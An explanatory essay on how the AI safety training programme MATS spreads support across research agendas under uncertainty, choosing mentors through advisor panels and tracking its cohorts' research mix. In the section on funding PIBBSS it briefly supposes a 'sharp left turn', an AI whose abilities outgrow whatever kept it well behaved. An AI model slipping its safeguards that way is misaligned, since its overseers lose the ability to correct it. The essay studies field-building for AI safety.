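# MATS's portfolio strategy: supporting many AI alignment research agendas under uncertainty

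## What MATS is and why uncertainty led it to back many agendas

MATS is a research training programme in AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. It began as SERI MATS, under the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, and later became ML Alignment & Theory Scholars. Since 2026 the initials have stood for Machine Alignment, Transparency, and Security Research. The programme pairs newcomers, called fellows (formerly scholars), with mentors who are established researchers at AI companies, nonprofits and universities. Its stated main goal is to grow the AI safety and security research fields.

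A scholar spends roughly three months, usually in Berkeley or London, on a research project guided by a mentor. According to MATS's *Winter 2026* page, staff research managers meet most scholars and mentors every week. Scholars traditionally submit a research plan halfway through and present their work at a closing symposium. For the autumn 2026 cohort, MATS offered a stipend of $5,000 a month and $8,000 a month for computing, plus housing, meals and travel.

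Ryan Kidd, who runs the programme, joined its pilot as a participant in late 2021, while doing a physics PhD in Australia. He told the podcast Into AI Safety in February 2026 that the pilot had five people, who did a part-time reading group for six weeks and then two months of research. He gave the organisers recommendations, they invited him to help run the next round, and most of them soon left. He was co-executive director from 2022 until 2026, when he became chief executive. The second round had about 30 scholars and the winter 2023–24 round had 63. By the time Kidd was raising money for 2026, MATS was supporting 100 scholars twice a year and had 446 alumni. He wanted summer and winter cohorts of 120 and a third round each autumn. MATS then scheduled the first autumn round for September 2026.

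MATS groups most of its research into a handful of tracks. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside AI models, and researchers in its mechanistic branch try to reverse-engineer the models' computations. Evaluations test what a model can do and how it tends to behave. Oversight and control covers ways to supervise AI systems and to limit the harm from ones that may not be trustworthy. Agent foundations is the mathematical and conceptual study of goal-directed agents. Governance mentors work on policy and how to enforce it, and security mentors work on keeping powerful models from people who shouldn't have them. A research agenda is a narrower line of work within a track, with its own account of what could go wrong with AI and how the research would help. Two mentors in the same track can have quite different agendas.

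### The argument from uncertainty

MATS wants to prevent a catastrophe, but nobody can yet check which of these agendas lowers the risk of one. Kidd has written that the reduction in risk is "unobservable directly in the near-term" and that nearer substitutes for it "might be highly misleading". Citations, job placements and new organisations can all increase while the risk stays the same. The case for a portfolio starts from the fact that MATS has to choose mentors without being able to measure whose work reduces the risk.

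Kidd (2023), in *Parallelizing AI alignment research*, set out his thinking as a list of cruxes, the points on which he expected the discussion to turn. The first was that alignment research (work on getting AI systems to do what people intend) "should be parallelized more", and he gave five reasons:

- Timelines may be short, so the existing teams may not have time to try things one after another.
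- The field is pre-paradigmatic: researchers have no settled account of the problem or of what counts as progress. It therefore needs more plans, especially for the worst case.
- Agendas should have "decorrelated failure modes", so that whatever sinks one leaves others afloat.
- New funders were arriving who needed knowledgeable people to lead projects, and who might choose worse ones if they found none.
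- Alignment organisations should stay small, because one that outgrows its capacity to manage research dilutes its vision.

Only the second and third reasons support a variety of agendas. The other three support having more teams, and would apply even if every team worked on the same agenda. A person can therefore accept Kidd's case for growth and reject his case for breadth, or the reverse.

Kidd's second crux was that research leads are the scarce resource. These are people who can "own" a threat model (an account of how AI might cause harm) and a plan for dealing with it. He called research contributors a serial bottleneck and leads a parallel one. Another engineer speeds up an existing agenda, whereas another lead can start a new one, or redirect an old one when a new kind of AI undermines its assumptions. His evidence was anecdotal. Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, had shrunk partly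 because it could not train or hire more research managers. After a long hiring freeze, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest groups in the field, had hired five people as soon as one new lead joined.

The third crux was that mentorship and a cohort of peers are the best way to produce leads. This conflicts somewhat with the wish for variety, since people tend to turn out like their mentors. Kidd's answer was the slogan "Download, but don't defer", meaning that scholars should take in their mentor's model of the problem and then attack it. He pointed to scholars who had criticised their own mentors' agendas. The three agendas were shard theory (an account of how training shapes an AI system's values), natural abstractions (the hypothesis that different minds converge on similar concepts) and infra-Bayesianism (a mathematical theory of agents facing deep uncertainty).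 These examples show that at least some scholars felt free to disagree, though three are too few to show that this was common.

At about the same time, a critic raised a harder objection with the programme's organisers. The critic argued that leading AI companies planned to have AI systems do the alignment research, and had no plan to align language models once and for all. The AI systems' output would then swamp much of the work MATS scholars were learning to produce. The critic concluded that MATS should train people to judge and break alignment proposals, and keep up some original research as a hedge in case the AI systems fell short.

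Kidd accepted the word "hedge" and replied that MATS was supporting agendas that might "pay off" in different worlds. The work of MATS mentors at the time illustrates this. Tests for dangerous capabilities are most valuable if governments or companies will act on a bad result. Mathematical work on agents in general keeps its value if today's architectures are replaced. Research on averting an AI arms race matters even if the technical problem turns out to be easy. But Kidd thought the critic had missed how the agendas could help one another. Interpretability, for instance, might let AI auditors examine the internals of the model they are checking, or contribute to methods for steering it. He also thought the line between generating and evaluating ideas was blurry, because two AI systems built to generate proposals could criticize each other's.

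By 2026 the critic's premise had become the field's main plan, and Kidd drew nearly the opposite conclusion from it. In *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, he said that most of the field's people and money were going towards an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), an AI system that speeds up alignment research more than AI capabilities. For planning he used a median date of about 2033 for human-level general AI, taken from the forecasting site Metaculus, with a 20% chance by 2028. He wanted more attention on the early dates because they leave less time to prepare.

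Kidd argued that agendas needing decades could still be worth supporting despite this, because AI labour might compress the decades. A plan that would take until 2063 at human speed could produce results much sooner, and the further people have already taken it, the easier it is to hand over. This is a decent reason to give slow agendas some support, but it gives little guidance on how much, since an AI system able to do thirty years of research in two may not need much of a head start.

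### What one more mentor adds

Whether agendas compete or combine also affects how much each mentor adds. When MATS explained how it chose mentors for winter 2023–24, it acknowledged that the value of one more mentor depends on which others are already in, because the interactions between agendas are not additive. So the organisers can't simply score every applicant and take the top twenty. A third mentor on an agenda that two others already cover, however good, may add less than a mentor on a less promising agenda that could still work if all the others failed.

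Complementary agendas, by contrast, are worth more together than separately. Suppose one mentor's method for detecting deception in a model has a 30% chance of working, another's method for removing it has an independent 30% chance, and neither is any use alone. Backing just one mentor then adds nothing, while backing both adds a 9% chance of success. MATS planned one cohort at a time and relied on rules of thumb rather than trying to solve this selection problem in full.

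### An illustrative calculation

The following numbers are made up to illustrate the arithmetic behind "decorrelated failure modes." Nobody knows the real ones.

Suppose five agendas each have a 10% chance of solving the problem with a fifth of the available resources, and one success is enough. If their outcomes are independent, the chance that all five fail is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 41%. That chance drops to 10% if the agendas all succeed or fail together.

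If all the resources go to a single agenda instead, it gets five times as much, and its chance of success depends on how quickly returns diminish. If the chance grows with the square root of resources, it rises to 10% × √5, or about 22%, and spreading the resources is better. If the chance grows in proportion to resources, it rises to 50%, and concentrating them is better. Concentration beats five independent bets only when returns are close to proportional. If the chance grows as resources to the power *a*, then *a* must be above about 0.88.

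Kidd's remark about small organisations implies that returns do diminish that much, and MATS's own experience offers some support. In winter 2023–24, 95% of the mentors it surveyed said that an additional scholar would take time from their own projects, and MATS observed that a new mentor's first scholar could be worth more than an experienced mentor's eighth. But this shows diminishing returns for a mentor, and an agenda can always add mentors. An agenda may also need a minimum team size to make progress, in which case five thinly staffed teams could each fail at something one full team would have managed.

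Independence is the shakier assumption. Suppose all five agendas depend on a premise that has a 50% chance of being true, for example that AI companies will let outside researchers inspect their models. Each agenda has a 20% chance of working if the premise is true and none if it is false. Each still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance that at least one works is now 34%. If the premise instead has a 20% chance of being true, and each agenda has a 50% chance of working when it is, the figure falls to 19%. However the money is divided among those five, the figure can't then exceed 20%, the chance that the premise is true. Adding a sixth agenda that doesn't depend on the premise would help.

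A portfolio with many tracks can therefore be less diverse than it looks. Much of the work in evaluations, oversight and interpretability depends on the assumptions that dangerous systems will resemble today's language models and that someone with power over those systems will act on what researchers find. If either assumption is wrong, many agendas will fail together. Kidd made decorrelated failures a goal in 2023 but did not propose a way to measure them.

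Concentration can also win because one agenda is simply better. If returns still follow a square root, the agendas are still independent, and four of them stay at 10%, putting everything on the fifth agenda beats an even split once its chance of success with 20% of the resources passes about 22%. That is only a little over twice the chance of its rivals. Plenty of researchers presumably think their own agenda is that much better, but they would name different agendas.

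Even a clear favourite shouldn't get all the support in this model. With square-root returns, the first small amount of support for each agenda is the most productive, so the best split is uneven but gives every agenda something. Giving the others nothing would make sense only if an agenda needed a minimum amount of support to produce anything, or if returns hardly diminished.

The calculation also makes the portfolio look better than it is, because it assigns a failed agenda a value of zero, and alignment research can do harm. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers, started as safety work and helped to make chatbots a commercial product. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that "all safety work is capabilities work", and he was undecided about whether this particular method had sped up AI unnecessarily. If an agenda has a fair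 chance of making matters worse, the fact that its failures are uncorrelated with those of other agendas isn't enough reason to include it.

Kidd offered one possible defence in a forum comment. He wrote that someone who thinks doom is the default might want to fund many "blue sky interventions", because the upside then outweighs the downside. This defence is weaker if doom is less likely, and Kidd's own outlook is mixed. In the January interview, he said the world seemed to be in "a better scenario than many imagined", but also that the current pace of development would lead to a lot of trouble.

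### What Kidd argued in 2026

In a recent interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Kidd compared MATS to an index fund, meaning that it treats many theories of change (accounts of how a piece of research would reduce risk) as valid and that he tries not to hold opinions "very loudly". He later said "I advocate a portfolio" and complained that AI safety had historically been "argmaxy", after argmax, the mathematical operation that picks the option with the highest score and ignores the rest.

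In the same answer, however, Kidd advised strong "iterators", MATS's term for researchers who advance an existing agenda by experiment, against dropping their work to look for a new paradigm. The field's central ideas, he said, "are still our actual best bets". Index investing is meant to avoid this kind of judgment about which options are best. Kidd wants more people on the leading agendas and enough support elsewhere for the alternatives to survive, which is close to the uneven split that follows from the square-root model.

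In his introduction, the interviewer, Nathan Labenz, concluded that experts disagree so much that great uncertainty, together with a portfolio approach to research, is "the only position one can confidently defend". His guest, Kidd, made no such claim, and disagreement among experts isn't enough to support it. The claim also requires that work on each agenda have diminishing returns and that the agendas not all fail together. Labenz donates to MATS, which sponsors his podcast, though he said the episode was not part of the sponsorship.

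Kidd returned to the subject a month later on Into AI Safety, where he said MATS might want 20 different "moonshot" bets, each small, that together make up a lot of the portfolio. He described much of the programme's history as boosting marginal agendas.

The host, Jacob Haimes, asked whether MATS was training too many people to carry out research and too few to start new lines of it. Kidd answered that the people he thinks are the best in the field at creating research agendas, many of whom run labs, tell him they have more ideas than people to carry them out. Others believe that every existing idea is hopeless and that only radically new ones will do. Kidd asked how they would recognise a good idea, and said that with reasoning that loose "you could rule out anything".

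This is a fair point against dismissing whole agendas on theory alone. But it also counts against Kidd, because if nobody can reliably spot an agenda that will fail, it is hard to see how anyone can be sure which bets are best. Also, the lab heads who report a surplus of ideas have already attracted support for their own.

Haimes also asked why the programme focuses on existential risk, the threat to humanity's survival, if it wants to involve as many people as possible. Kidd said that catastrophic risk was the central target but not the only one, and that MATS had supported mentors working on digital sentience and on totalitarian uses of AI. He added that almost all of the research aimed at preventing catastrophe is useful even if AI never poses a threat on that scale, because it makes systems more robust and less likely to cause small harms. Supporting such research therefore also hedges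 against being wrong about the danger itself. But companies have their own reasons to fund research that makes their products more reliable, and the more widely useful an agenda is, the more likely it is that somebody would have pursued it without MATS.

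## How neglected research is weighed and mentors are chosen

The argument from neglectedness is that MATS adds little by supporting research that a company or university would have supported anyway. The next scholar should go where one more person makes the most difference, which depends on both how good the agenda is and how many people already work on it.

Suppose, as in the earlier calculation, that an agenda's chance of success grows with the square root of its headcount. If one agenda has 90 researchers, another has 10, and the two are equally promising, a newcomer adds about three times as much to the smaller one. The smaller agenda could therefore be only a third as promising and still be an equally good place to send the next scholar. If it were a tenth as promising, it would be the wrong choice despite having fewer researchers.

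A low headcount can also be a sign that an agenda is unpromising. Researchers sometimes avoid an agenda because they have looked at it and found it hopeless, and sometimes because it leads to few papers and jobs. Only agendas avoided for the second reason are especially good to support, and an outsider can't easily tell them from the hopeless ones.

MATS built neglectedness into its criteria early on. For the summer 2023 cohort, Rocket, Gil and colleagues (2023) listed five things the organisers chiefly considered about a prospective mentor:

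- how much the agenda might reduce catastrophic risk at the margin
- how much "exploration value" it offered, meaning what the field would learn from trying it, especially if researchers later needed a new paradigm
- how much research and mentoring experience the person had
- what the person would do without MATS
- how supporting the person would shape ideas and talent across the field.

For winter 2023–24 the organisers added a sixth consideration, the opinion of trusted experts, and explained the last two on the list. A mentor who already has a supply of PhD students, or an employer with a good hiring system, may not need MATS. And a cohort of about 60 was large relative to a field of about 500 technical researchers, so MATS could steer the field without meaning to. If 20 scholars joined an agenda that had 40 people, it would grow by half in one season and be much less neglected by the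 next.

In the organisers' survey of that winter's mentors, 74% of respondents said mentoring took time from the projects they pursued outside MATS. Some said they would otherwise have mentored for another programme, so MATS contributed less in those cases than it appeared to.

### Why Kidd funded PIBBSS

In September 2024 Kidd applied the argument to a whole programme when he gave $25,000 through Manifund, a charitable funding platform, to PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behaviour in Biological and Social Systems). PIBBSS helps academics, many from outside computer science, move into AI safety. *Why I funded PIBBSS* (Kidd, 2024) describes its work as mainly "blue sky" research, some of it unlikely to pay off. Kidd thought this work might be critical if AI systems turned out to be unable to do alignment research, or if human-level AI took longer to arrive than he expected. It might also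 matter in a "sharp left turn", in which an AI system's abilities suddenly outgrow whatever had kept it well behaved.

He estimated that MATS's own technical research was about half basic (interpretability, evaluations and agent foundations) and half applied (oversight, control and value alignment). He called this mix the "better holistic strategy", but he was funding a programme that did little besides blue-sky research because, he explained, AI companies and MATS already covered the rest. Such a programme could benefit a field that already had plenty of applied work, although a field that did only blue-sky research would be badly prepared for the futures he thought most likely.

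On this reasoning, only the whole field's portfolio matters, so no single programme has to be balanced. This is consistent but awkward for MATS, because it implies that if the companies' safety teams already do a lot of applied research, MATS should move away from an even mix and towards whatever those teams leave out.

The memo's partial answer is that MATS would be bad at developing "Connectors", people who link theory to experiment and sometimes start new paradigms. Kidd thought they needed 12 to 24 months to develop, whereas MATS lasted ten weeks with an optional four-month extension. MATS also picked scholars to suit established mentors rather than for their own ideas, and mostly taught them scientific and engineering skills. A separate programme built for Connectors could fill the gap better than MATS could by changing its mix.

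In explaining his grant to PIBBSS, Kidd acknowledged that he didn't really know how to evaluate speculative research and hadn't examined how the organisation chose its applicants. He preferred to defer to experts, whom he expected PIBBSS to provide. He also thought the donation was "not very counterfactual" because PIBBSS already had a large budget, so he gave only the minimum the project had requested. The research was thus more neglected than the organisation, and he still considered the grant meaningful because the large funders had been moving away from agent foundations and interpretability.

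He also worried that PIBBSS was drifting towards mainstream interpretability, and urged it to "embrace the weird". Nora Ammann, who had led the programme until that June, replied that she had not been entirely happy with its research output after two years. She said many theoretical projects had seemed compelling but produced nothing tangible, because they lacked feedback from experiments. She wanted roughly 10–15% of the fellowship to be empirical machine learning, and would start to worry above 20%.

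### Would anyone use the theory?

A commenter on the memo doubted that speculative work would pay off even in the scenarios meant to justify it. The commenter's argument concerned takeoff, the speed at which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it:

1. A slow takeoff makes alignment much easier.
2. All the prominent approaches therefore depend heavily on a slow takeoff.
3. Nobody knows how fast takeoff will be, and most people have given up trying to find out.
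4. So even if agent foundations researchers do good work, developers will go ahead with the easier methods. If takeoff is slow, things will probably be fine, and if it is fast, "we die".

The commenter saw two possible solutions. Researchers might find evidence of a fast takeoff strong enough to make companies pause or drop their plans, or theorists might find a method so good that companies would prefer it even in a slow takeoff. The commenter thought both were unlikely, but said extra work on them could still be worthwhile.

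This is a good objection, and it applies to more than agent foundations. A hedge helps only if the bad scenario happens, the research succeeds, and somebody with power uses it. The usual case for hedging leaves out the last condition. If the chances are 20%, 10% and 10% (invented figures), the hedge has a 0.2% chance of helping.

Kidd replied that takeoff speed mattered less to his decision than the time left before human-level AI and the chance of a sharp left turn. He thought agent foundations would be most useful in two situations. In the first, AI progress stalls, leaving time to design highly reliable agents. In the second, developers build AI systems capable of alignment research, agree to a moratorium on superintelligence, and use those systems to work on aligning it. Existing theory would then help human overseers judge the systems' output. The commenter still saw a problem with the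 first scenario but thought the second was probably the best argument for agent foundations.

A stall looks less likely now than it did in 2024, so the case for theory depends mostly on the moratorium scenario. That argument differs from the one in the memo, where Kidd valued blue-sky research partly as insurance in case AI systems couldn't do alignment research. In his reply, AI systems can do it, and theory makes their work easier to check. That may be a better reason to support theory, but it diversifies the portfolio less, because theory's success would depend on the field's main plan working and on a political agreement.

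### From one person's reading to a panel

MATS at first chose mentors informally. Kidd told Haimes that when he took charge of choosing mentors for the second round, he mostly picked people whose writing had influenced him or who spent time at the Berkeley office where he worked. He later thought this was an arbitrary way to shape a young field, and it worried him more once MATS had funding for 60 scholars. In 2023 the executives reviewed a form from each prospective mentor, using the criteria above, and allocated places according to their own judgment of marginal value. They planned an advisory board for later cohorts, partly to be accountable to more people.

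Kidd also had a practical motive. He told Haimes that from early on he had studied how the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) made decisions, and had assembled a committee of the leading experts it consulted. Haimes suggested that this meant choosing mentors to suit the funder. Kidd disagreed, saying that the funder trusted MATS's process and that MATS did not consult it on which mentors to choose.

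A committee that takes no instructions from a funder can still share its opinions. If the same experts advise both, MATS will tend to favour research that the funder would have supported anyway, which works against the neglectedness criterion. Kidd also told Haimes that it was "not at all easy" to find things worth funding that Coefficient Giving had missed. This may be because there are few good neglected projects, or because one circle of experts is deciding what counts as good. Kidd said a little later that many things that should get funding don't.

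### The winter 2024–25 procedure

Daniel Filan, who ran mentor selection at the time, and Kidd wrote the fullest account of how the panel works. For winter 2024–25, MATS had 87 prospective mentors who together wanted 223 scholars, but it expected to take 80. It described its solution as a "chain of trust" in which staff choose advisors, advisors choose mentors, mentors choose scholars, and scholars often choose their projects, with MATS overseeing each step.

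The staff listed about 100 candidate advisors, cut the list to about 30 and invited all of those. The twelve who were available came from safety nonprofits, AI companies' safety teams, policy think tanks and grantmakers. Each mentor applicant described their field, their experience, the projects they might supervise and the number of scholars they could take. Advisors could score an applicant from 1 to 10, give a minimum and an ideal number of scholars, state their confidence, note any conflict of interest and add written comments.

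Most advisors concentrated on applicants in their own areas. The median applicant received four ratings, and all but one received at least three. The exception applied late and received one rating.

MATS chose mentors mainly by their average scores and the recommended numbers of scholars, allowing for confidence and conflicts of interest. It generally accepted mentors with an average of 7 or more. It also chose some between 5 and 7 to make the research more diverse, partly to offset biases it suspected in its panel. It paid special attention to advisors who specialised in certain neglected areas when considering those areas. The cut-offs also depended on the number of places available.

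MATS then assigned scholar places to accepted mentors according to their ratings and the advisors' recommendations. For returning mentors, it also used ratings from their former scholars and its own research managers. Some mentors took fewer scholars than MATS offered, so it gave the spare places to other mentors and turned to its waiting list, again considering average ratings and diversity. It also accepted one late applicant because they were very prominent in the field. The final cohort had 38 mentors and 77 scholars.

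Ratings therefore affected both whether MATS accepted a mentor and how many scholars that mentor got. A mentor accepted for diversity with a rating of 5.5 would probably get fewer scholars than one rated 8, so a cohort can look more varied when counted by mentors than by scholars.

### What averaging does to a divisive agenda

Some invented ratings show how this procedure handles disagreement.

| Four advisors' ratings | Average | Result under the rule of thumb |
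|---|---|---|
| 7, 7, 7, 7 | 7 | Accepted |
| 9, 9, 3, 3 | 6 | Up to MATS |
| 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6 | Up to MATS |
| 10, 3, 3, 3 | 4.75 | Rejected |

An agenda that everyone on the panel finds fairly good gets in automatically, but the staff must decide on one that has the same average rating because half the panel loves it and the rest rate it lower.

Whether this is a mistake depends on why the advisors disagree. If all four are making rough estimates of the same thing, 6 is the best guess and the agenda with four 7s is better. But if the advisors belong to two camps with different pictures of the problem, and each camp is equally likely to be right, the agenda is equally likely to be a 9 or a 3. If each extra point stands for twice the value, a 7 is worth 128 units, a 9 is worth 512 and a 3 is worth 8. The divisive agenda is then worth 260 on average, about double the safe choice. Rocket and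 colleagues believed that most of MATS's impact comes from a few exceptional scholars. If most of the value of agendas also comes from a few exceptional ones, averaging the scores undervalues the divisive ones.

Advisors' confidence also matters, but MATS gave no formula for weighting it. Two 9s and two 3s average 6, but the average rises to 7 if the 9s count double because those advisors know the area best, and falls to 5 if the 3s count double instead. The same four scores could therefore put an applicant at either edge of the discretionary band.

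The band can rescue the agenda with two enthusiasts if staff look at the individual scores. It doesn't help an agenda with one enthusiast and three firm sceptics, and a new paradigm might well start out that way. MATS could make an exception, as it did for the prominent latecomer, but an obscure researcher with a strange idea is less likely to get one. The band also can't help research whose advocates never apply.

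The panel's make-up adds to the problem. Six of the twelve advisors worked on control or red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), and six on some kind of interpretability. Three worked on cooperative AI, agent foundations or value alignment, including only one on agent foundations. These groups overlap because most advisors named several fields.

Since nearly every application had at least three ratings, an agent foundations applicant would normally have had at least two from people outside the area, while a control applicant could have been rated entirely by control advisors. Specialists may be too generous to their own field, and outsiders may miss its strengths, so a 7 in control and a 7 in agent foundations may not indicate the same quality. Giving the lone specialist's rating extra weight helps, but then support for a whole area depends heavily on one person's taste.

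### The dispute over anonymous advisors

MATS published these counts without naming the advisors. A commenter objected that the counts were close to useless, because knowing that someone had worked at an AI company or was interested in control told a reader very little about that person's judgment. The commenter wanted more specific criteria or, ideally, a list of names, so that there would be somebody to hold accountable.

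MATS replied that it had promised not to identify advisors without their consent, and that anonymity let them rate people honestly without fear of reprisals. It compared the system to anonymous peer review at a journal, where the integrity of the process depends on the editors, who in this case were MATS's staff and its main funders. The commenter answered that anonymous review is a recent invention with a poor record, and that most peer review in the history of science had worked without anonymity. As a compromise, advisors could choose whether to be named. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, another funder in the field, had named only a minority of its recommenders, and the commenter thought even that had helped.

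MATS later did much as the commenter proposed and named ten of the twelve: Neel Nanda, Lee Sharkey, Ethan Perez, Buck Shlegeris, Marius Hobbhahn, Adam Gleave, Lawrence Chan, Lewis Hammond, Alex Lawsen and Michael Aird. The other two asked to stay anonymous. All ten named advisors returned for summer 2025, when MATS added Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, Ben Garfinkel, Caspar Oesterheld, Jesse Clifton and Nate Thomas. Gietelink Oldenziel, Oesterheld and Clifton are known for work on agent foundations or cooperative AI, so the panel became somewhat less lopsided.

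The names let outsiders check things they couldn't learn from the counts. Perez, Sharkey and Nanda, for example, had all been MATS mentors in summer 2023. MATS said it ignored advisors' ratings of themselves, which suggests that some advisors were also applying. Those advisors would have been rating their competitors for the same 80 places, and it's unclear whether MATS treated that as a conflict of interest. Publishing the names but keeping individual scores secret seems a sensible compromise, since advisors can still be blunt about colleagues. But outsiders can't tell whether an agenda wasn't selected because the panel disliked it or because the staff passed it over.

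### What changed for 2026

MATS kept the panel for 2026 but changed how it used the scores. The share of prospective mentors it accepted had fallen from 100% in summer 2022 to about half of the 115 applicants for summer 2025 and, according to Kidd, 27% for winter 2026.

Kidd told Haimes that 275 people applied to be mentors for summer 2026 and that 30 advisors reviewed them. MATS accepted roughly the top 10% outright and rejected the bottom 40%. About half of the accepted mentors came from the middle group. In that group, staff accepted or rejected returning mentors based on their past ratings. For new mentors, staff listed the agendas they thought deserved a boost, added mentors who worked on those, and filled the remaining places on merit.

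Kidd said MATS rejected about 80% of mentor applicants, which would leave around 55, but MATS's *Summer 2026* page advertised 100 mentors. Scholars could also join research groups such as Anthropic's Alignment Science team, so one application may sometimes have covered several people, which could explain the difference.

The written list improves on picking for diversity case by case, because staff have to decide what is missing before they fill the gaps. It also gives MATS's own opinions more influence than the phrase "chain of trust" suggests. If Kidd's percentages are right, someone in the middle group had about a one in five chance of being chosen, and staff used the list to help decide who was.

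Kidd wants to check these choices against results, such as where alumni find work. But he suggested asking the mentor selection committee which employers count as good placements. If the committee has a blind spot, its members would probably overlook the same thing when they judge the results.

An agenda that MATS rejects may still find support elsewhere. Kidd said that at least 100 prospective mentors, and perhaps 150, had met MATS's standard without getting a place. He said that over the past two or three years he had passed their names to as many other training programmes as he could find.

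## How the mix of mentors and research changed across cohorts

MATS has variously reported the make-up of its cohorts by mentors, by scholars, and by the scholars' projects or talks. These measures can give quite different results, because a mentor with ten scholars adds one to a count of mentors but ten to a count of scholars, and a single talk can touch on two fields. The percentages below are comparable only when they measure the same thing.

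| Cohort | Scholars | Mentors | Research mix | What the percentages count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | 60 | 15 | Evaluations or demonstrations about 33%, mechanistic interpretability about 20% | Final projects |
| Winter 2023–24 | 63 | 23 | Interpretability 52%, including mechanistic 37% | Talks |
| Winter 2023–24 | 63 | 23 | Interpretability 44%, evaluations and demonstrations 18%, oversight and control 17%, agent foundations 8%, formal verification 3% | Scholars |
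| Summer 2024 | – | about 43 | Interpretability 33%, oversight and control 21%, evaluations 21%, governance 10%, other 15% | Mentors, with pairs counted once |
| Winter 2024–25 | 77 | 38 | Oversight and control 29%, evaluations 21%, interpretability 18%, governance 16%, agency 16% | Mentors |
| Winter 2024–25 | 77 | 38 | Oversight and control 31%, interpretability 23%, evaluations 22%, agency 13%, governance 10% | Scholars |
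| Summer 2025 | 98 | 57 | – | – |
| Winter 2026 | – | – | Evaluations 27%, interpretability 26%, oversight and control 18%, agency 12%, governance 10%, security 9% | Probably mentors |
| Summer 2026 | 120 planned | 100 advertised | – | – |

### Too much interpretability

In summer 2023, Rocket and colleagues counted a dozen agendas among the 15 mentors, ten of whom had returned from the previous winter. About a third of the final projects involved evaluations or demonstrations (experiments that get a model to show worrying behaviour). A fifth involved mechanistic interpretability.

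Six months later, interpretability featured in 52% of the scholars' talks and took up the whole first day of a two-day symposium, Drew, Kidd and Vaughan reported in *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*. Mechanistic interpretability alone featured in 37% of talks, nearly double its share of projects in the summer. Although one figure counts talks and the other counts projects, scholars gave talks about their projects, so the near-doubling is probably real. In the comments, Kidd gave a lower figure of 44% for interpretability as a whole because he was counting scholars.

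Neel Nanda contributed a lot to this. He accepted 30 people into a month of remote training in mechanistic interpretability and brought ten of them to the main programme, where they made up about a sixth of the cohort and more than a third of its interpretability scholars.

The retrospective also gives two counts of that winter's mentors. Its opening mentions 20, but further down Drew and colleagues named 23, 7 returning and 16 new. The lower count may treat some teams of co-mentors as one mentor, as MATS did in some of its statistics a year later. The higher count is better because readers can check it against the list of names.

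Drew and colleagues concluded that mechanistic interpretability was over-represented. They set no target, but planned to shrink its share and support more work on evaluations, control and scalable oversight (ways to supervise AI systems on tasks that people can't easily check).

The cut wasn't obvious in the next cohort. Kidd, in *AI Safety Fieldbuilding*, a set of slides from 2024, listed the summer 2024 mentors by field. There were 39 entries covering about 43 people, because some mentors worked in pairs:

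- interpretability: 13 entries
- oversight and control: 8
- evaluations: 8
- governance: 4
- value alignment: 3
- cooperative AI, the study of how AI systems can cooperate with one another and with people: 2
- provably safe AI: 1, for Yoshua Bengio and the research institute Mila.

Interpretability was still the largest field by a clear margin. It is hard to tell whether its share had fallen since the winter, because the winter figures count talks and scholars.

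In winter 2024–25, 23% of scholars had an interpretability mentor, compared with the 44% doing interpretability a year earlier. The number of scholars in interpretability fell from about 28 to 18, while the cohort grew from 63 to 77. Oversight and control grew from about 11 scholars to 24, and evaluations from about 11 to 17.

### How selection reshaped the pool

For winter 2024–25, MATS published the numbers at every stage, which show how selection changed the mix. The "agency" track covers cooperative AI, agent foundations, shard theory and research on how AI systems could learn people's values.

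| Track | Applicants | Accepted mentors | Acceptance rate | Scholars | Scholars per mentor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 24 | 7 | 29% | 18 | 2.6 |
| Oversight and control | 18 | 11 | 61% | 24 | 2.2 |
| Evaluations | 14 | 8 | 57% | 17 | 2.1 |
| Governance | 15 | 6 | 40% | 8 | 1.3 |
| Agency | 15 | 6 | 40% | 10 | 1.7 |
| Total | 86 | 38 | 44% | 77 | 2.0 |

(The applicants add up to 86, one fewer than the 87 who MATS said applied.)

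MATS accepted applicants to mentor in oversight and control at about twice the rate of applicants in interpretability. This gap is consistent with the plan to cut interpretability, but it doesn't prove that MATS enforced the plan. The advisors might have given interpretability applicants lower ratings, perhaps because a fashionable field attracts more weak applications. Hostility to interpretability seems an unlikely explanation, since half the advisors worked on it.

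The interpretability mentors MATS accepted had the most scholars each, which partly offset the cut. Interpretability had 18% of mentors and 23% of scholars, while governance had 16% of mentors and 10% of scholars.

One way to measure how evenly a cohort is spread is the effective number of tracks. If *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the tracks' shares, it is

N = 1 / (*p*₁² + *p*₂² + …).

N is 5 when a cohort is split evenly across five tracks and 1 when everyone is in the same track. For the accepted mentors, the squared shares add up to (11² + 8² + 7² + 6² + 6²) / 38², or 0.212, so N, the reciprocal of that sum, is about 4.7. N is about 4.8 for the applicants and 4.4 for the scholars.

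So selection changed which tracks were big without making the mix more even. The gap between 4.8 and 4.7 is too small to matter, and the drop to 4.4 comes mostly from the small allocations to governance and agency mentors. The scholars were still spread more evenly than a year before. Kidd's figures for winter 2023–24 give about 3.7, if the tenth of scholars he didn't itemise count as one group.

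An even spread isn't a goal in itself, and the number depends on how MATS draws its categories. The seven fields in Kidd's summer 2024 slides give 4.7, while merging the three smallest gives 4.4, even though the research is the same. Broad tracks also hide variety. Research on how AI systems bargain and research on how to infer people's values would both count as agency.

MATS also assigned more scholars to each mentor. The median scholar shared a mentor with one other scholar in summer 2024 and with two others in winter 2024–25. More mentors had three to five scholars, so their agendas got bigger teams.

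### Adding governance

MATS wanted governance mentors for some time before it got many. In the comments on the retrospective by Drew and colleagues, Kidd said MATS had supported Richard Ngo and Daniel Kokotajlo in winter 2022–23, but neither took scholars beyond the training phase. For summer 2023, it approached seven governance and strategy researchers, but only one was interested. It tried again that winter with little success. Before summer 2024, it contacted 25 people and heard from seven more potential mentors. Kidd counted four governance mentors for that summer, or six including two who mainly worked on value alignment.

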